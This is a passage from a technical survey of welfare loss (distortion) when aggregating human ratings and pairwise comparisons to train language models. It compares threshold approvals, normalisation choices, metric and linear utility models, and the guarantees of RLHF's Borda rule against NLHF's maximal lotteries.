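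The noise makes small differences in utility hard to detect with a finite number of raters, a problem that disappears in the limit of infinitely many. At $\beta = 1$, raising everyone's utility for an output by 0.05 raises its approval rate by only about one percentage point, and a difference of that size reaches two standard errors only with some 20,000 labels per output.

The large losses in the last column also require very unusual data. In one example, $\beta = 20$ and the curve is centred at 0.5. Everyone values output A at 0.15, while about one rater in 1,060 values output B at 0.62 and the rest value it at 0. Both outputs get about 9 approvals per 10,000 labels, although A has 256 times the welfare of B. A designer would notice approval rates this low.

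The winner's approval rate $\overline{h}(w)$ therefore gives a simple check on the loss. The winner's average utility is at least $\overline{h}(w)/b$, and no output's average utility exceeds 1, so the loss is at most $b/\overline{h}(w)$, whatever $a$ is. In the worst row of the table $b$ is about 1.48, so if half the raters approve the winner, the loss is at most a factor of 3. An approval rate near zero is a reason to ask again with a more lenient question.

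### Lenient and strict raters

So far we have assumed that every rater has the same approval curve. Real raters differ, and some are lenient about everything. If all raters judge every output, these differences do little harm. A rater who approves everything or nothing adds the same amount to every output's count, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

When raters judge different outputs, one output can get a higher approval rate because its raters are more lenient. Suppose two outputs are equally good, and lenient raters approve 90% of outputs while strict ones approve 20%. If lenient raters provide 70% of the first output's labels and 30% of the second's, the expected approval rates are 69% and 41%. Assigning raters to outputs at random removes this bias on average. The bias remains if users choose what to rate, for example because patient people read long answers to the end and also give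 approval more easily.

A correlation between thresholds and utilities is harder to remove. The derivation of $b/a$ assumes that a rater's threshold is independent of how much they value a particular output. Suppose thresholds are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, but each rater values output A at 99% of their own threshold. Nobody approves A, although its average utility is 0.495. Output B is worth 0.01 to the 1% of raters with the lowest thresholds and nothing to anyone else. B wins with 1% approval and an average utility of 0.0001, so welfare is lower by a factor of 4,950. If thresholds were independent of utilities, a uniform distribution would guarantee a factor of 1, meaning no loss.

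The same problem could arise in less extreme cases. An experienced programmer may get more from a good code review than a beginner does and also demand more before approving it. The approvals then understate the value of outputs that experts need. This can't be detected from plain-button data, however much is collected, because each answer shows only which side of the rater's threshold the value lies on. Thresholds that the designer draws at random are independent of the utilities by construction. This is a strong reason to assign thresholds even when the raters' own are already diverse.

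### The cost of unknown thresholds

Private thresholds make ranking difficult even if raters agree completely about the outputs. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies a model in which each output has one score between 0 and 1 that all raters share. Each rater approves, without error, the outputs whose scores exceed a private threshold. The designer wants to rank the outputs but knows neither the scores nor the thresholds. If thresholds are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an output's score equals the probability that a random rater approves it, so the approval share is again an unbiased estimate of the score.

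A rater can separate two outputs only if their threshold lies between the two scores. For $m$ uniformly distributed scores, neighbouring outputs are about $1/m$ apart on average, but many are much closer. The chance that none of $n$ random thresholds falls between two given neighbours is about $m/(m+n)$, which leaves about

$$\frac{m^2}{m+n}$$

neighbouring pairs in unknown order. With 100 outputs, 100 raters leave about 50 such pairs, 1,000 raters leave 9, and it takes about 10,000 to get down to one. A near-perfect ranking therefore needs order $m^2$ raters, as Villemaud and colleagues prove in general. A perfect one needs infinitely many in expectation, even for two outputs, because the two scores may be arbitrarily close.

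Comparisons avoid the problem because any rater can say which of two outputs is better, whatever their threshold. A standard sorting method needs order $m\log m$ answers to rank $m$ outputs, or about 660 for 100 outputs. Villemaud and colleagues' best method for ratings needs order $m^2\log m$. It first asks a new rater a few questions to roughly locate their threshold, then asks about the outputs near it. Most of these ratings go toward locating thresholds that only separate outputs the method has already separated.

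The number of raters also depends on how well thresholds match scores. If $f_X$ is the density of the scores and $f_Y$ that of the thresholds, the number grows in proportion to

$$\int_0^1 \frac{f_X(y)^2}{f_Y(y)}\,dy,$$

which is 1 when the two densities are the same and larger otherwise. For the mild mismatch in Villemaud and colleagues' simulations it is 1.2. If nearly all scores lie between 0.8 and 1 while thresholds remain uniform, it is about 5. Outputs from one good model may well be crowded together like this, and a question such as "Is this answer excellent?" would then separate them better than "Is this answer acceptable?". A rating scale with $k$ levels and independent private thresholds divides the number of raters by $k-1$, so five stars reduce it to a quarter. It still grows like $m^2$.

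The difficulty comes more from not knowing the thresholds than from using ratings. A designer who could set the thresholds could find each output's score by repeated halving, asking first whether it exceeds 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. About $2\log_2 m$ questions per output determine the scores to within $1/m^2$, which is enough to order nearly all pairs. For 100 outputs this is about 1,330 questions, only twice the number of comparisons needed to sort them. But the raters would have to distinguish utilities that differ by 0.0001, which no person can do.

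Choosing one good output is also much easier than ranking all of them. If $n$ raters with uniform thresholds judge every output, the most-approved one passes every threshold that the best one passes. Its score therefore falls short of the best by at most the distance from the best score down to the next threshold, which is at most $1/(n+1)$ on average. With 99 raters the expected shortfall is at most 0.01, although about half the neighbouring pairs among 100 outputs are still in unknown order. The unresolved pairs are mostly those whose order makes little difference to welfare. This depends on the raters agreeing about the outputs. When they disagree, the counts take many more raters to settle, as in the calculation for separate random thresholds.

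## Utilities that are not normalised or that have structure

Unit-sum utilities and a common threshold are hard to reconcile with ordinary thumbs-up data. Suppose one rater approves all $m$ outputs for a prompt and another approves none. With a common threshold $\tau$ and utilities that add up to 1, the first rater's answers imply $m\tau \le 1$ and the second rater's imply $m\tau > 1$. If both answered accurately, their thresholds or their utility totals must differ. Feedback on a chatbot probably contains many such pairs, since some people like nearly everything it writes and others like almost nothing.

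Normalisation also changes how much each rater counts. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, one rater might value one output at 0.02 and the other three at 0, while a second rater values the four at 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. After normalisation, the first rater gives 1 to one output and 0 to the rest, while the second gives 0.27 to the favourite and 0.24 to each of the others. The first rater hardly benefits from any output but now has far more influence than the second on which one counts as best.

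### Equal totals and equal stakes

Normalisation is usually defended on grounds of fairness. Aziz, in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, compares giving each voter's utilities a fixed total to giving each voter one vote, and notes that it stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating all their utilities. Another reason, which Aziz calls "self-serving", is that researchers can prove few useful bounds without normalisation.

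Aziz also derives a guarantee that does not require comparing utilities between raters. If a rule always achieves at least $1/D$ of the best normalised welfare, no other output can give every rater more than $D$ times the utility of the rule's choice. This holds whatever scale each rater uses, because rescaling a rater's utilities leaves the ratios between them unchanged. The guarantee is weak when raters disagree, because any output that is one rater's unique favourite satisfies it with $D = 1$, even if every other rater finds that output worthless.

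*Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) treats unit-sum utilities as an assumption that everyone has the same amount at stake. In its example, a city votes on allowing taller buildings. Ten per cent of residents are renters who gain 100 each if the proposal passes, and the other 90% are homeowners who gain 1 each if it fails. Per hundred residents, passing is worth 1,000 and failing is worth 90, yet the majority rejects the proposal. Normalisation changes these totals to 10 and 90, so rejection counts as optimal and the elevenfold loss is not measured.

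One proposal is to weight each voter by an estimate of their stakes. With accurate weights, deterministic rules based on rankings can guarantee a distortion of $m$, and randomised ones a distortion of order $\sqrt{m}$, whatever the size of the utilities. If the estimates are wrong by a factor of up to $\delta$, the guarantee weakens by that factor.

The same idea works for approvals. Let $s_i$ be the total of rater $i$'s utilities. The designer asks the rater to approve every output that provides at least a share $\tau$ of this total, and weights each approval by $s_i$. A rater with a weight of 3 is then equivalent to three identical raters with unit-sum utilities, so the bounds of $4m$ and $2\sqrt{m}$ still apply. A company could estimate weights from the task, giving more weight to someone checking a drug interaction than to someone asking for a limerick. However, the total is an awkward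 measure of stakes, because a rater who values every output at 0.9 has a large total but loses nothing whichever output the rule picks.

### Ratings on an absolute scale

Suppose utilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with no fixed total, and raters still share the same thresholds. If every rater places every output below the lowest threshold $\tau_t$, a deterministic rule must still pick some output $w$. All raters may value $w$ at 0 and another output at just under $\tau_t$, so the loss is unbounded.

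Any lottery over $m$ outputs gives some output a probability of at most $1/m$. If all raters value that output at just under $\tau_t$ and the rest at 0, the lottery achieves at most $1/m$ of the best welfare. A uniformly random pick always achieves at least $1/m$ of the best welfare, with or without normalisation. The best possible guarantee is therefore a factor of exactly $m$, however many levels the form has.

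Lowering the last threshold until it separates "worth nothing" from "worth something" does not help. Raters may value one output far more than the others and still place every output above the threshold. The same argument then gives a loss that approaches $m$.

The recovery from order $m$ to order $\sqrt{m}$ depends on normalisation. Latifian and colleagues' proof of the $2\sqrt{m}$ bound uses the random pick's guaranteed welfare of $n/m$. Without normalisation, the random pick guarantees only $1/m$ of the best welfare, however small that is. When the reports are empty, their half-and-half rule can then lose a factor of $2m$, which for 100 outputs is 200 instead of 20.

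### Measuring the loss as a difference

The unbounded ratio can describe a trivial loss. If the best output has an average utility of 0.001 and the chosen one has 0, the ratio is infinite but the average rater has lost only 0.001. The alternative is to subtract. Write $\overline{u}(x)$ for the average utility of output $x$ over all raters. The *additive loss* of a rule is the largest possible value of

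$$\max_x \overline{u}(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim f(S)}\big[\overline{u}(x)\big]$$

over all utilities consistent with the reports.

For this measure, evenly spaced thresholds are best. Place $t$ of them at $1/(t+1), 2/(t+1), \dots, t/(t+1)$, so that each level has a width of $1/(t+1)$. Let $v(x)$ be the average virtual utility of $x$, which credits each rater with the bottom of the level they chose, and let the rule pick the output $w$ with the highest $v$. Since a virtual utility is too low by at most the width of a level,

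$$\overline{u}(w) \;\ge\; v(w) \;\ge\; v(x^*) \;\ge\; \overline{u}(x^*) - \frac{1}{t+1}.$$

The deterministic loss is at most 0.5 for thumbs up or down and 0.2 for five levels. No other spacing of the thresholds improves on this, because with $t$ thresholds at least one level has a width of $1/(t+1)$ or more. If all raters place all outputs in that level, the chosen output may be at the bottom of it and another output at the top.

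The geometric thresholds that minimise the ratio allow a large additive loss. On the five-level scale with thresholds at 0.005, 0.019, 0.071 and 0.266, the top level runs from 0.266 to 1, so the loss can reach 0.73.

A lottery hardly changes the worst case. When every output is in the same level, the lottery picks some output with probability at most $1/m$. If that one is at the top of the level and the others are at the bottom, the loss is $(1-1/m)$ times the level's width. A suitable lottery achieves this bound on all reports. Number the levels from 0 to $t$, let $L(x)$ be the average level of output $x$, and pick $x$ with probability

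$$p(x) = \max\{0,\; L(x) - \lambda\},$$

where the cut-off $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The worst case for any output $x$ puts it at the top of its levels and the others at the bottom of theirs. Working this out for each $x$ gives a loss of at most

$$\frac{1 - \sum_x p(x)^2}{t+1} \;\le\; \frac{1 - 1/m}{t+1},$$

because the squares of $m$ probabilities add up to at least $1/m$.

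| Rating form | Deterministic | Randomised, 2 outputs | Randomised, 4 outputs | Randomised, 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.495 |
| Five levels | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.198 |
| Ten levels | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.099 |

Randomising reduces the worst-case loss by half with two outputs, but by 1% with 100. Moving from thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings to a five-level scale reduces it by 60%, regardless of the number of outputs.

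The lottery can help more on particular reports. Suppose ten raters judge four outputs at a threshold of 0.5. Six approve only A and four approve only B. Picking A can lose 0.4, since B may have an average utility of 0.7 and A only 0.3. The lottery picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and loses at most 0.24.

### Ratio or difference

*Worst-Case Voting When the Stakes Are High* (Kahng and Kehne, 2022) argues for the additive measure in elections where some alternative may bring a great deal of welfare. Two prompts illustrate why. On the first, the best output has an average utility of 0.02 and the model returns one with 0.002. On the second, the figures are 0.9 and 0.45. By ratio, the first failure is five times as bad as the second (10 against 2), but the average user loses 25 times as much utility on the second. Summing the differences over the many prompts a model answers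 gives the total utility lost, but summing the ratios does not.

The first prompt could also be a question about a rare disease. Perhaps 2% of the raters have the disease and value the best answer at 1, while the others have no use for it. The additive loss of 0.018 then looks negligible only because the designer averaged over people who would never ask the question. If the raters had all been patients, both measures would have shown the failure. When a general panel rates specialised answers, the ratio is better than the additive loss at showing that a few people have lost nearly everything.

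Measuring the loss as a difference also requires a scale with fixed ends. If "1" means a perfect answer to one rater and a useful one to another, a loss of 0.2 has no clear meaning. The ratio at least stays the same if all utilities double. A small additive bound is also hard to get from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, and a bound of 0.5 still allows the rule to return a worthless output when the best output has an average utility of 0.5.

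For a form whose levels have written descriptions, used on many prompts by the kind of people who ask them, the difference seems the better measure. The practical conflict is smaller than the worst cases suggest, because a difference bound becomes a ratio bound once the winner's ratings are known. The best output's average utility is at most $v(w) + 1/(t+1)$, so the ratio is at most

$$1 + \frac{1}{(t+1)\,v(w)}.$$

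With five rating levels and an average virtual utility of 0.6 for the winner, the loss is at most a factor of 1.33, regardless of the number of outputs. With thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings and 50% approval, it is at most a factor of 3. The choice of measure makes a large difference only when the winner has poor ratings.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) points out that noise in the answers complicates either measure. The paper describes distortion as a difference in utility, and suggests averaging welfare over the noise and taking the worst case only over the utilities.

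### Utilities as distances

Structure can replace normalisation. In the *metric* model, raters and outputs are points in a space, a rater's cost for an output is the distance between them, and the goal is to minimise the total cost. Distances obey the triangle inequality: a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, the rater is at least as far from $b$ as from $a$. The triangle inequality then implies that the rater's distance from $b$ is at least half the distance between $a$ and $b$. A ranking therefore also limits how good $b$ can be for that rater.

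This is enough to keep the loss constant as $m$ grows. Suppose one rater prefers $a$, another prefers $b$, and the two outputs are 2 apart. If a deterministic rule picks $a$, its supporter may be halfway between the outputs, while the other rater is at $b$. The total distance is then 1 + 2 = 3 for $a$ and 1 + 0 = 1 for $b$. No deterministic rule based on rankings can guarantee less than this factor of 3, and some rules achieve it. Randomising helps only a little. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of 2.1248 for a lottery, and earlier work had shown that no lottery can guarantee less than 2.11264.

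*Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals*, by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, reduces the deterministic factor from 3 to $1+\sqrt{2}$, about 2.41. Under its relative threshold, each rater approves every output whose cost is at most $\alpha$ times that of their favourite. The result assumes that the designer knows the distances between outputs, but not those between raters and outputs. For each output, the rule finds the distance to the nearest output each rater approves and sums these distances over all raters. It then picks the output with the smallest sum.

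The proof divides raters by whether they approve the best output $o$.

1. Rater $i$'s cost for the winner is at most the cost of some approved output plus the distance from that output to the winner. Summed over raters, the second part is no larger than the corresponding sum for $o$, because the rule minimised it.
2. If rater $i$ approves $o$, the distance from $o$ to the approved set is 0, and every approved output costs at most $\alpha$ times as much as $o$. The rater contributes at most $\alpha$ times their cost for $o$.
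3. If rater $i$ does not approve $o$, their favourite costs less than $1/\alpha$ of what $o$ costs. Approved outputs then cost less than $o$, and the distance from the favourite to $o$ is at most $1 + 1/\alpha$ times the cost of $o$. The rater contributes at most $2 + 1/\alpha$ times that cost.

The larger of $\alpha$ and $2+1/\alpha$ is smallest at $\alpha = 1+\sqrt{2}$, where the two are equal. The rule does not use rankings, although the same paper studies the case where the designer has them.

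| Information available to a deterministic rule | Best possible loss in total cost |
|---|---|
| Rankings, with or without distances between outputs | 3 |
| Approvals alone | of order $n$ |
| Approvals and rankings | between 2.41 and 3 |
| Approvals and distances | 2.41 |
| All three | between 2 and 2.41 |

Approvals alone do badly because they don't show which outputs are near each other. Suppose each of 100 raters is located exactly at a different output, their favourite, and so approves only that one. The rule may pick an output that is very far from the other 99, which are close together, and the loss then approaches a factor of 99.

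Rules that only count approvals need a good way to decide where each rater should stop approving. Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, note that telling everyone to approve their top few options has unbounded distortion. Approving everything within a well-chosen common distance guarantees a distortion of at most 11/3, but rankings do not reveal which distance to use. In their method, voters first name their favourites, then each voter approves down their list until the approved options include the favourites of about 38% of voters. This guarantees a distortion of at most $2+\sqrt{5}$, or about 4.24.

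The metric model probably suits disagreements about tone or length better than disagreements about whether an answer is useful. If one rater is close to both a poem and a proof, the two outputs must be close to each other, so no other rater can find one excellent and the other terrible. Cai and colleagues defend the model on other grounds. The rule is not given the distances, so its guarantee must hold for all distances that fit the rankings, and they take this as a sign that the rule behaves reasonably.

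Keeping average distance within a constant factor of the optimum also doesn't guarantee any welfare. If utility is 1 minus distance, an average distance of 1 is only 3 times an average distance of 1/3, but it gives an average utility of 0 instead of 2/3.

### Utilities that are linear in features

Language models represent a text as an *embedding*, a list of $d$ numbers that describe its features. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, assume that each rater has a weight for every feature, and that the rater's utility for an output is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Weights and features are non-negative, and each rater's weights and each output's features add up to 1. The outputs must also be varied enough that, for each rater, some mixture of them has features that match the rater's weights.

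With these assumptions, the loss from rankings depends on $d$ instead of $m$. Every deterministic rule loses a factor of at least order $d^2$ in the worst case, and the best one they found loses at most order $d^3$. For each feature, that rule selects the output that has the most of it, then picks whichever of these outputs is the favourite of the most raters. If the designer knows the embeddings, randomised rules can limit the loss to order $\sqrt{d}$, which is optimal. If not, the bound is of order $d$.

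These results use rankings, but the proofs for threshold approvals also carry over. Ge and colleagues construct a lottery over outputs whose average features are as close as possible to equal, and show that its welfare is at least $n/d$, so the best output also has at least this welfare. Replacing $n/m$ with $n/d$ in the earlier proofs gives a deterministic bound of $4d$ at a threshold of $1/(2d)$. At a threshold of $1/\sqrt{d}$, choosing between the most-approved output and their lottery with a fair coin gives a bound of $2\sqrt{d}$.

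| Report from each rater | Deterministic rules | Randomised rules, known embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | between $d^2$ and $d^3$ | $\sqrt{d}$ |
| Approvals at one well-placed threshold | $d$ | $\sqrt{d}$ |

The orders in the approval row are the best possible, because the unit-sum model is the special case in which each output has a single feature of its own and $m = d$. The gap between deterministic and randomised rules therefore remains, with $d$ in place of $m$. For 10,000 outputs described by ten features, the approval guarantees are 40 for deterministic rules and about 6.3 for randomised rules, compared with 40,000 and 200 in the unit-sum model.

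A real embedding may have a thousand or more dimensions, and at a thousand the same formulas give 4,000 and 63. The benefit therefore depends on whether a few features explain what people value. Ge and colleagues' experiments with film ratings and an opinion survey give some reason for optimism, since the worst-case loss on the actual rankings fell as they used more dimensions, whereas the general bounds rise.

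The linear model still uses normalisation, however. Each rater's weights add up to 1 and must match some mixture of outputs, so each rater values some output at $1/d$ or more. With a threshold of at most $1/d$, every rater therefore approves at least one output, which rules out the empty reports that caused the unbounded loss on an absolute scale.

### Near-duplicates and the meaning of m

Each new wording of an answer counts as another output, so under unit-sum normalisation it changes the utilities as well as $m$. Suppose one rater values a proof at 0.8 and a summary at 0.2, and another has the opposite preference. Each output has a total welfare of 1. Now add three rewordings of the proof, which each rater values the same as the original. The first rater's utilities add up to 3.4 and the second's to 1.6, so normalisation gives the following:

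| | Each wording of the proof | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Second rater | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Social welfare | 0.36 | 0.56 |

The summary is now the better output by a clear margin, although nobody's opinion has changed. At a common threshold of 0.15, both raters would have approved both outputs before the additions, but now each approves only the one they prefer.

When utilities are measured on an absolute scale, this problem disappears. Approval counts are unaffected because raters can approve every wording of an answer they like. The additive bound of $1/(t+1)$ does not change either. But a uniformly random pick is more likely to land on an answer that has more wordings. If the designer sampled the outputs from the model as it was before feedback training, picking one at random reproduces that model's tendencies.

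The natural remedy is to count distinct answers instead of wordings. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that the standard way of learning a reward from pairwise comparisons is sensitive to near-duplicates, and correct this by giving less weight to responses that resemble others. Halpern and colleagues describe a response's weight as the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other candidate. A designer could use the same weights in the random branch of an approval rule, so that twenty wordings of one answer would together be about as likely to be chosen as a single wording.

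The weights and any count of distinct answers depend on how the designer measures similarity. Two replies to a medical question may differ only in where the decimal point falls in the dose. An embedding may well treat them as near-duplicates, while every rater who notices the difference values one highly and the other not at all.

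## Deterministic and randomised training on pairwise comparisons

Developers who train language models on human judgments mostly collect comparisons instead of approvals. A rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Comparisons need no threshold, but a single choice does not show how much better the chosen output is. With approvals at one common threshold, the best randomised rule loses a factor of order $\sqrt{m}$ and the best deterministic rule loses a factor of order $m$. With noisy comparisons, good randomised and deterministic rules have guarantees that do not depend on $m$ and differ by a factor of at most 2.

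### The Bradley-Terry model

Gölz and colleagues assume that rater $i$ prefers output $x$ to output $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(x)-u_i(y))\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as for noisy approvals. This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, applied to each rater separately. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 and need not add up to 1. At a response sharpness of $\beta = 5$, a rater picks the better output 99.3% of the time if the utilities differ by 1, 92.4% of the time if they differ by 0.5, and 62.2% of the time if they differ by 0.1.

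The noise in raters' answers is useful because it depends on how strongly they prefer one output to the other. If one rater could answer the same question many times, the designer could infer the difference in utility from how often the rater picked each output. In practice each rater answers once or a few times, and the designer sees only the win rate $p(x \succ y)$, the share of all raters who pick $x$ over $y$. A win rate of 60% may come from a mild preference that everyone shares or from strong preferences that conflict.

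### Borda scores and maximal lotteries

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one reward $r(x)$ to the answers, as if a single person had given them all, and then trains the model to produce outputs with a high reward. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted rewards rank the outputs by their *Borda score*, the probability that a random rater prefers an output to a randomly drawn comparison output. Let $\mu(z)$ be the probability of drawing output $z$ for a comparison. If the designer has plenty of data and every output can have its own reward, the best fit satisfies

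$$\mathrm{Borda}(x) \;=\; \sum_z \mu(z)\,p(x \succ z) \;=\; \sum_z \mu(z)\,\sigma\big(r(x)-r(z)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(x)$ for every output, so outputs with higher rewards have higher Borda scores. If nothing limits the training, the model eventually produces only the output with the highest score, so RLHF acts as a deterministic rule. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, does the same because it has the same optimum. Some developers replace the raters' split answers on each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the reward. The fitted reward then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks outputs by how many others they beat in majority contests.

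Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains without a reward. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a probability distribution over outputs, draw one output each, and win if raters prefer theirs. NLHF looks for a distribution that wins at least half the time on average against every other. For a single prompt, this distribution is a *maximal lottery*, the outcome of a randomised voting rule that long predates language models.

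If one output beats every other output in majority contests, the maximal lottery always picks it. Otherwise, the lottery can mix outputs. Suppose A beats B by 60% to 40%, B beats C by 55% to 45%, and C beats A by 65% to 35%. The lottery then gives each output a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which is 1/6 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/3 for C. This mixture wins half the time against each of the three outputs.

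These probabilities can change sharply with the population. If B's share against C falls from 55% to 50.5%, A's probability drops from 17% to 2%. If B's share falls further, to 49.5%, C beats both other outputs, so C's probability rises to 100% and B's drops from 59% to zero. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) demonstrates this sensitivity when the mix of raters shifts and proposes lotteries that optimise the worst case over a range of plausible mixes.

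### How the guarantee for NLHF works

As in the argument for noisy approvals, Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve by straight lines. If $\overline{u}(x)$ is again the average utility of $x$, then

$$p(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\big(L\,\overline{u}(x) - \ell\,\overline{u}(y)\big), \qquad L = \tfrac14, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

To see why, take one rater with utilities $u$ for $x$ and $v$ for $y$. If $u \ge v$, the curve lies below its tangent at 0, so the left side is at most $\beta L(u-v)$. If $u < v$, the curve lies below its chord from $-1$ to 0, so the left side is at most $\beta\ell(u-v)$. Since $\ell \le L$, both bounds are at most $\beta(Lu - \ell v)$, and averaging over raters gives the inequality.

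For NLHF, one application is enough. Its distribution wins at least half the time against the best output $x^*$, so

$$0 \;\le\; L\,\overline{u}(\mathrm{NLHF}) - \ell\,\overline{u}(x^*), \qquad \frac{\overline{u}(x^*)}{\overline{u}(\mathrm{NLHF})} \;\le\; \frac{L}{\ell} \;=\; \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This factor, close to $\beta/2$, is the same as for noisy approvals with a curve centred at 0. At $\beta = 5$ it is 2.53. Gölz and colleagues suggest choosing $\beta$ from raters' behaviour. If raters prefer a worthless output to a perfect one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the guarantee is about 2.34.

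The same argument gives a weaker result for the Borda rule, because the Borda winner is only guaranteed to do at least as well as $x^*$ against randomly drawn outputs, not to beat $x^*$ directly. Gölz and colleagues therefore apply the inequality twice, which squares the factor and gives 6.4 at $\beta = 5$.

### A minority that the comparisons hide

No method can improve on NLHF's guarantee if each rater answers one comparison. As in the earlier example with noisy approvals, the proof sets a small group with a lot at stake against a large group that hardly cares.

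Take $\beta = 5$. About 4.8% of raters value output $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 95.2% value $a$ at 0 and every other output at 0.02. When raters compare $a$ with another output, the minority picks $a$ 99.3% of the time and the majority picks it 47.5% of the time. The overall win rate is

$$0.048 \times 0.993 + 0.952 \times 0.475 \;\approx\; 0.50.$$

Every other pair also splits evenly, since nobody distinguishes between its outputs. The average utility of $a$ is 0.048 and that of every other output is 0.019, a ratio of 2.5, but the comparisons are fair coin flips whichever output is the valuable one. Again, no rule can do better than choosing at random, so with many outputs the loss approaches 2.5. Making the majority's utility smaller and adjusting the size of the minority raises the ratio to exactly $L/\ell$.

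With two or more comparisons per rater, the bound no longer covers every rule, but Gölz and colleagues show that it still holds for any rule that gives probability at most $1/m$ to an output that loses to all others. They raise the majority's utility for the other outputs very slightly, so that $a$ narrowly loses every contest. Both the Borda rule and maximal lotteries then have to avoid $a$, even though it is the best output. To escape the bound, the designer would need a rule that sometimes favours an output most raters vote against, because its supporters value it so highly.

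### Whether the gain comes from randomising

At $\beta = 5$, the upper bounds of 6.4 for RLHF and 2.5 for NLHF suggest a large benefit from randomising. However, better proofs have since closed much of the gap. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove that both Borda and Copeland lose at most

$$\frac{2L}{\ell} \;=\; \beta\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

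exactly twice the guarantee for maximal lotteries. At $\beta = 5$ this is 5.1.

Their argument for Copeland starts from the fact that a Copeland winner $w$ beats either the best output $x^*$ or some output $y$ that beats $x^*$. If $w$ beats $x^*$, the loss is at most $L/\ell$. Otherwise there are two cases.

- If $y$ has at least half the welfare of $x^*$, then $w$ has at least $\ell/L$ of the welfare of $y$, because it beats $y$. The total loss is at most $2L/\ell$.
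- If $y$ has less than half the welfare of $x^*$, the proof compares how $w$ and $x^*$ do against $y$. Relative to a worthless output, $w$ gains at most $\beta L\,\overline{u}(w)$ in win rate, while $x^*$ gains at least $\beta\ell\,(\overline{u}(x^*)-\overline{u}(y))$. Since $w$ does at least as well against $y$ as $x^*$ does, $L\,\overline{u}(w)$ is at least half of $\ell\,\overline{u}(x^*)$, and the loss is again at most $2L/\ell$.

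For small $\beta$, the squared factor $(L/\ell)^2$ is the better bound for both rules. The table below uses whichever bound is smaller, and its lower bounds for Borda come from a formula by Gölz and colleagues.

| Response sharpness $\beta$ | Maximal lottery (NLHF) | Borda (RLHF without a limit on drift) | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 | at most 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | between 3.5 and 5.1 | at most 5.1 |
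| 10 | 5.0 | between 8.0 and 10.0 | at most 10.0 |

The Borda rule is therefore worse than the maximal lottery, but its known bad cases suggest a cause other than determinism. The following example adapts Gölz and colleagues' construction to 100 outputs at $\beta = 5$. Outputs A and C are unique, and the other 98 are interchangeable wordings of an answer B.

| | A | Each wording of B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
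| Utility for 4.5% of raters | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 3.6% of raters | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Utility for 91.9% of raters | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Average utility | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| Win rate against a wording of B | 50.06% | 50% | 50.17% |
| Borda score | 50.08% | 50.00% | 50.15% |

C has the highest Borda score because it does slightly better than A against the 98 wordings of B, which make up nearly all the comparisons. RLHF without a limit on drift would always return C and lose a factor of 3.3, more than NLHF can lose at this $\beta$. But A beats C by 51.5% to 48.5% and also beats every wording of B. The maximal lottery picks A every time, and so does Copeland, which is deterministic. Here RLHF's whole loss comes from the Borda rule. (The win rates are so close that the designer would need more than two million comparisons to be confident that A beats a given wording of B.)

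More generally, if one output beats all others, the maximal lottery always picks it, so a deterministic rule that picks this output has the same guarantee of $L/\ell$. A lottery can improve the guarantee only when majorities form a cycle. With only two outputs there is always a majority winner or a tie, so randomising does not help.

Randomising can bring a large benefit when the comparisons form a cycle. Suppose X beats Z, Z beats Y and Y beats X, each by 51% to 49%. A deterministic rule that uses only the winner of each pair must choose one of the three. Alipour and Goyal construct utilities that produce these comparisons even though Z is nearly worthless.

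| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 5.7% of raters | just under 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 3.7% of raters | 1 | 0 | $0.16/\beta$ |
| Utility for 90.6% of raters | 0 | 0 | $0.16/\beta$ |
| Average utility | about 0.09 | 0.057 | $0.15/\beta$ |

The three outputs could exchange roles without changing the reports, so whichever output the rule picks may be in Z's position. If it is, the rule loses a factor of about 60 at $\beta = 100$. The maximal lottery picks each output with probability 1/3 and loses less than a factor of 2.

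With margins ever closer to zero, this construction shows that such rules lose at least about $5\beta/8$ when $\beta$ is large. This bound applies to every deterministic rule that uses majority margins rounded to some fixed precision, including Copeland. For Copeland, Alipour and Goyal prove a stronger lower bound close to $\beta$. Since the maximal lottery loses at most about $\beta/2$, the worst case for deterministic rules of this class is at least 25% higher. It need not be more than twice as high, because Copeland's is not. The $5\beta/8$ bound only applies for large $\beta$, so it does not establish how much of the gap at $\beta = 5$ is unavoidable.

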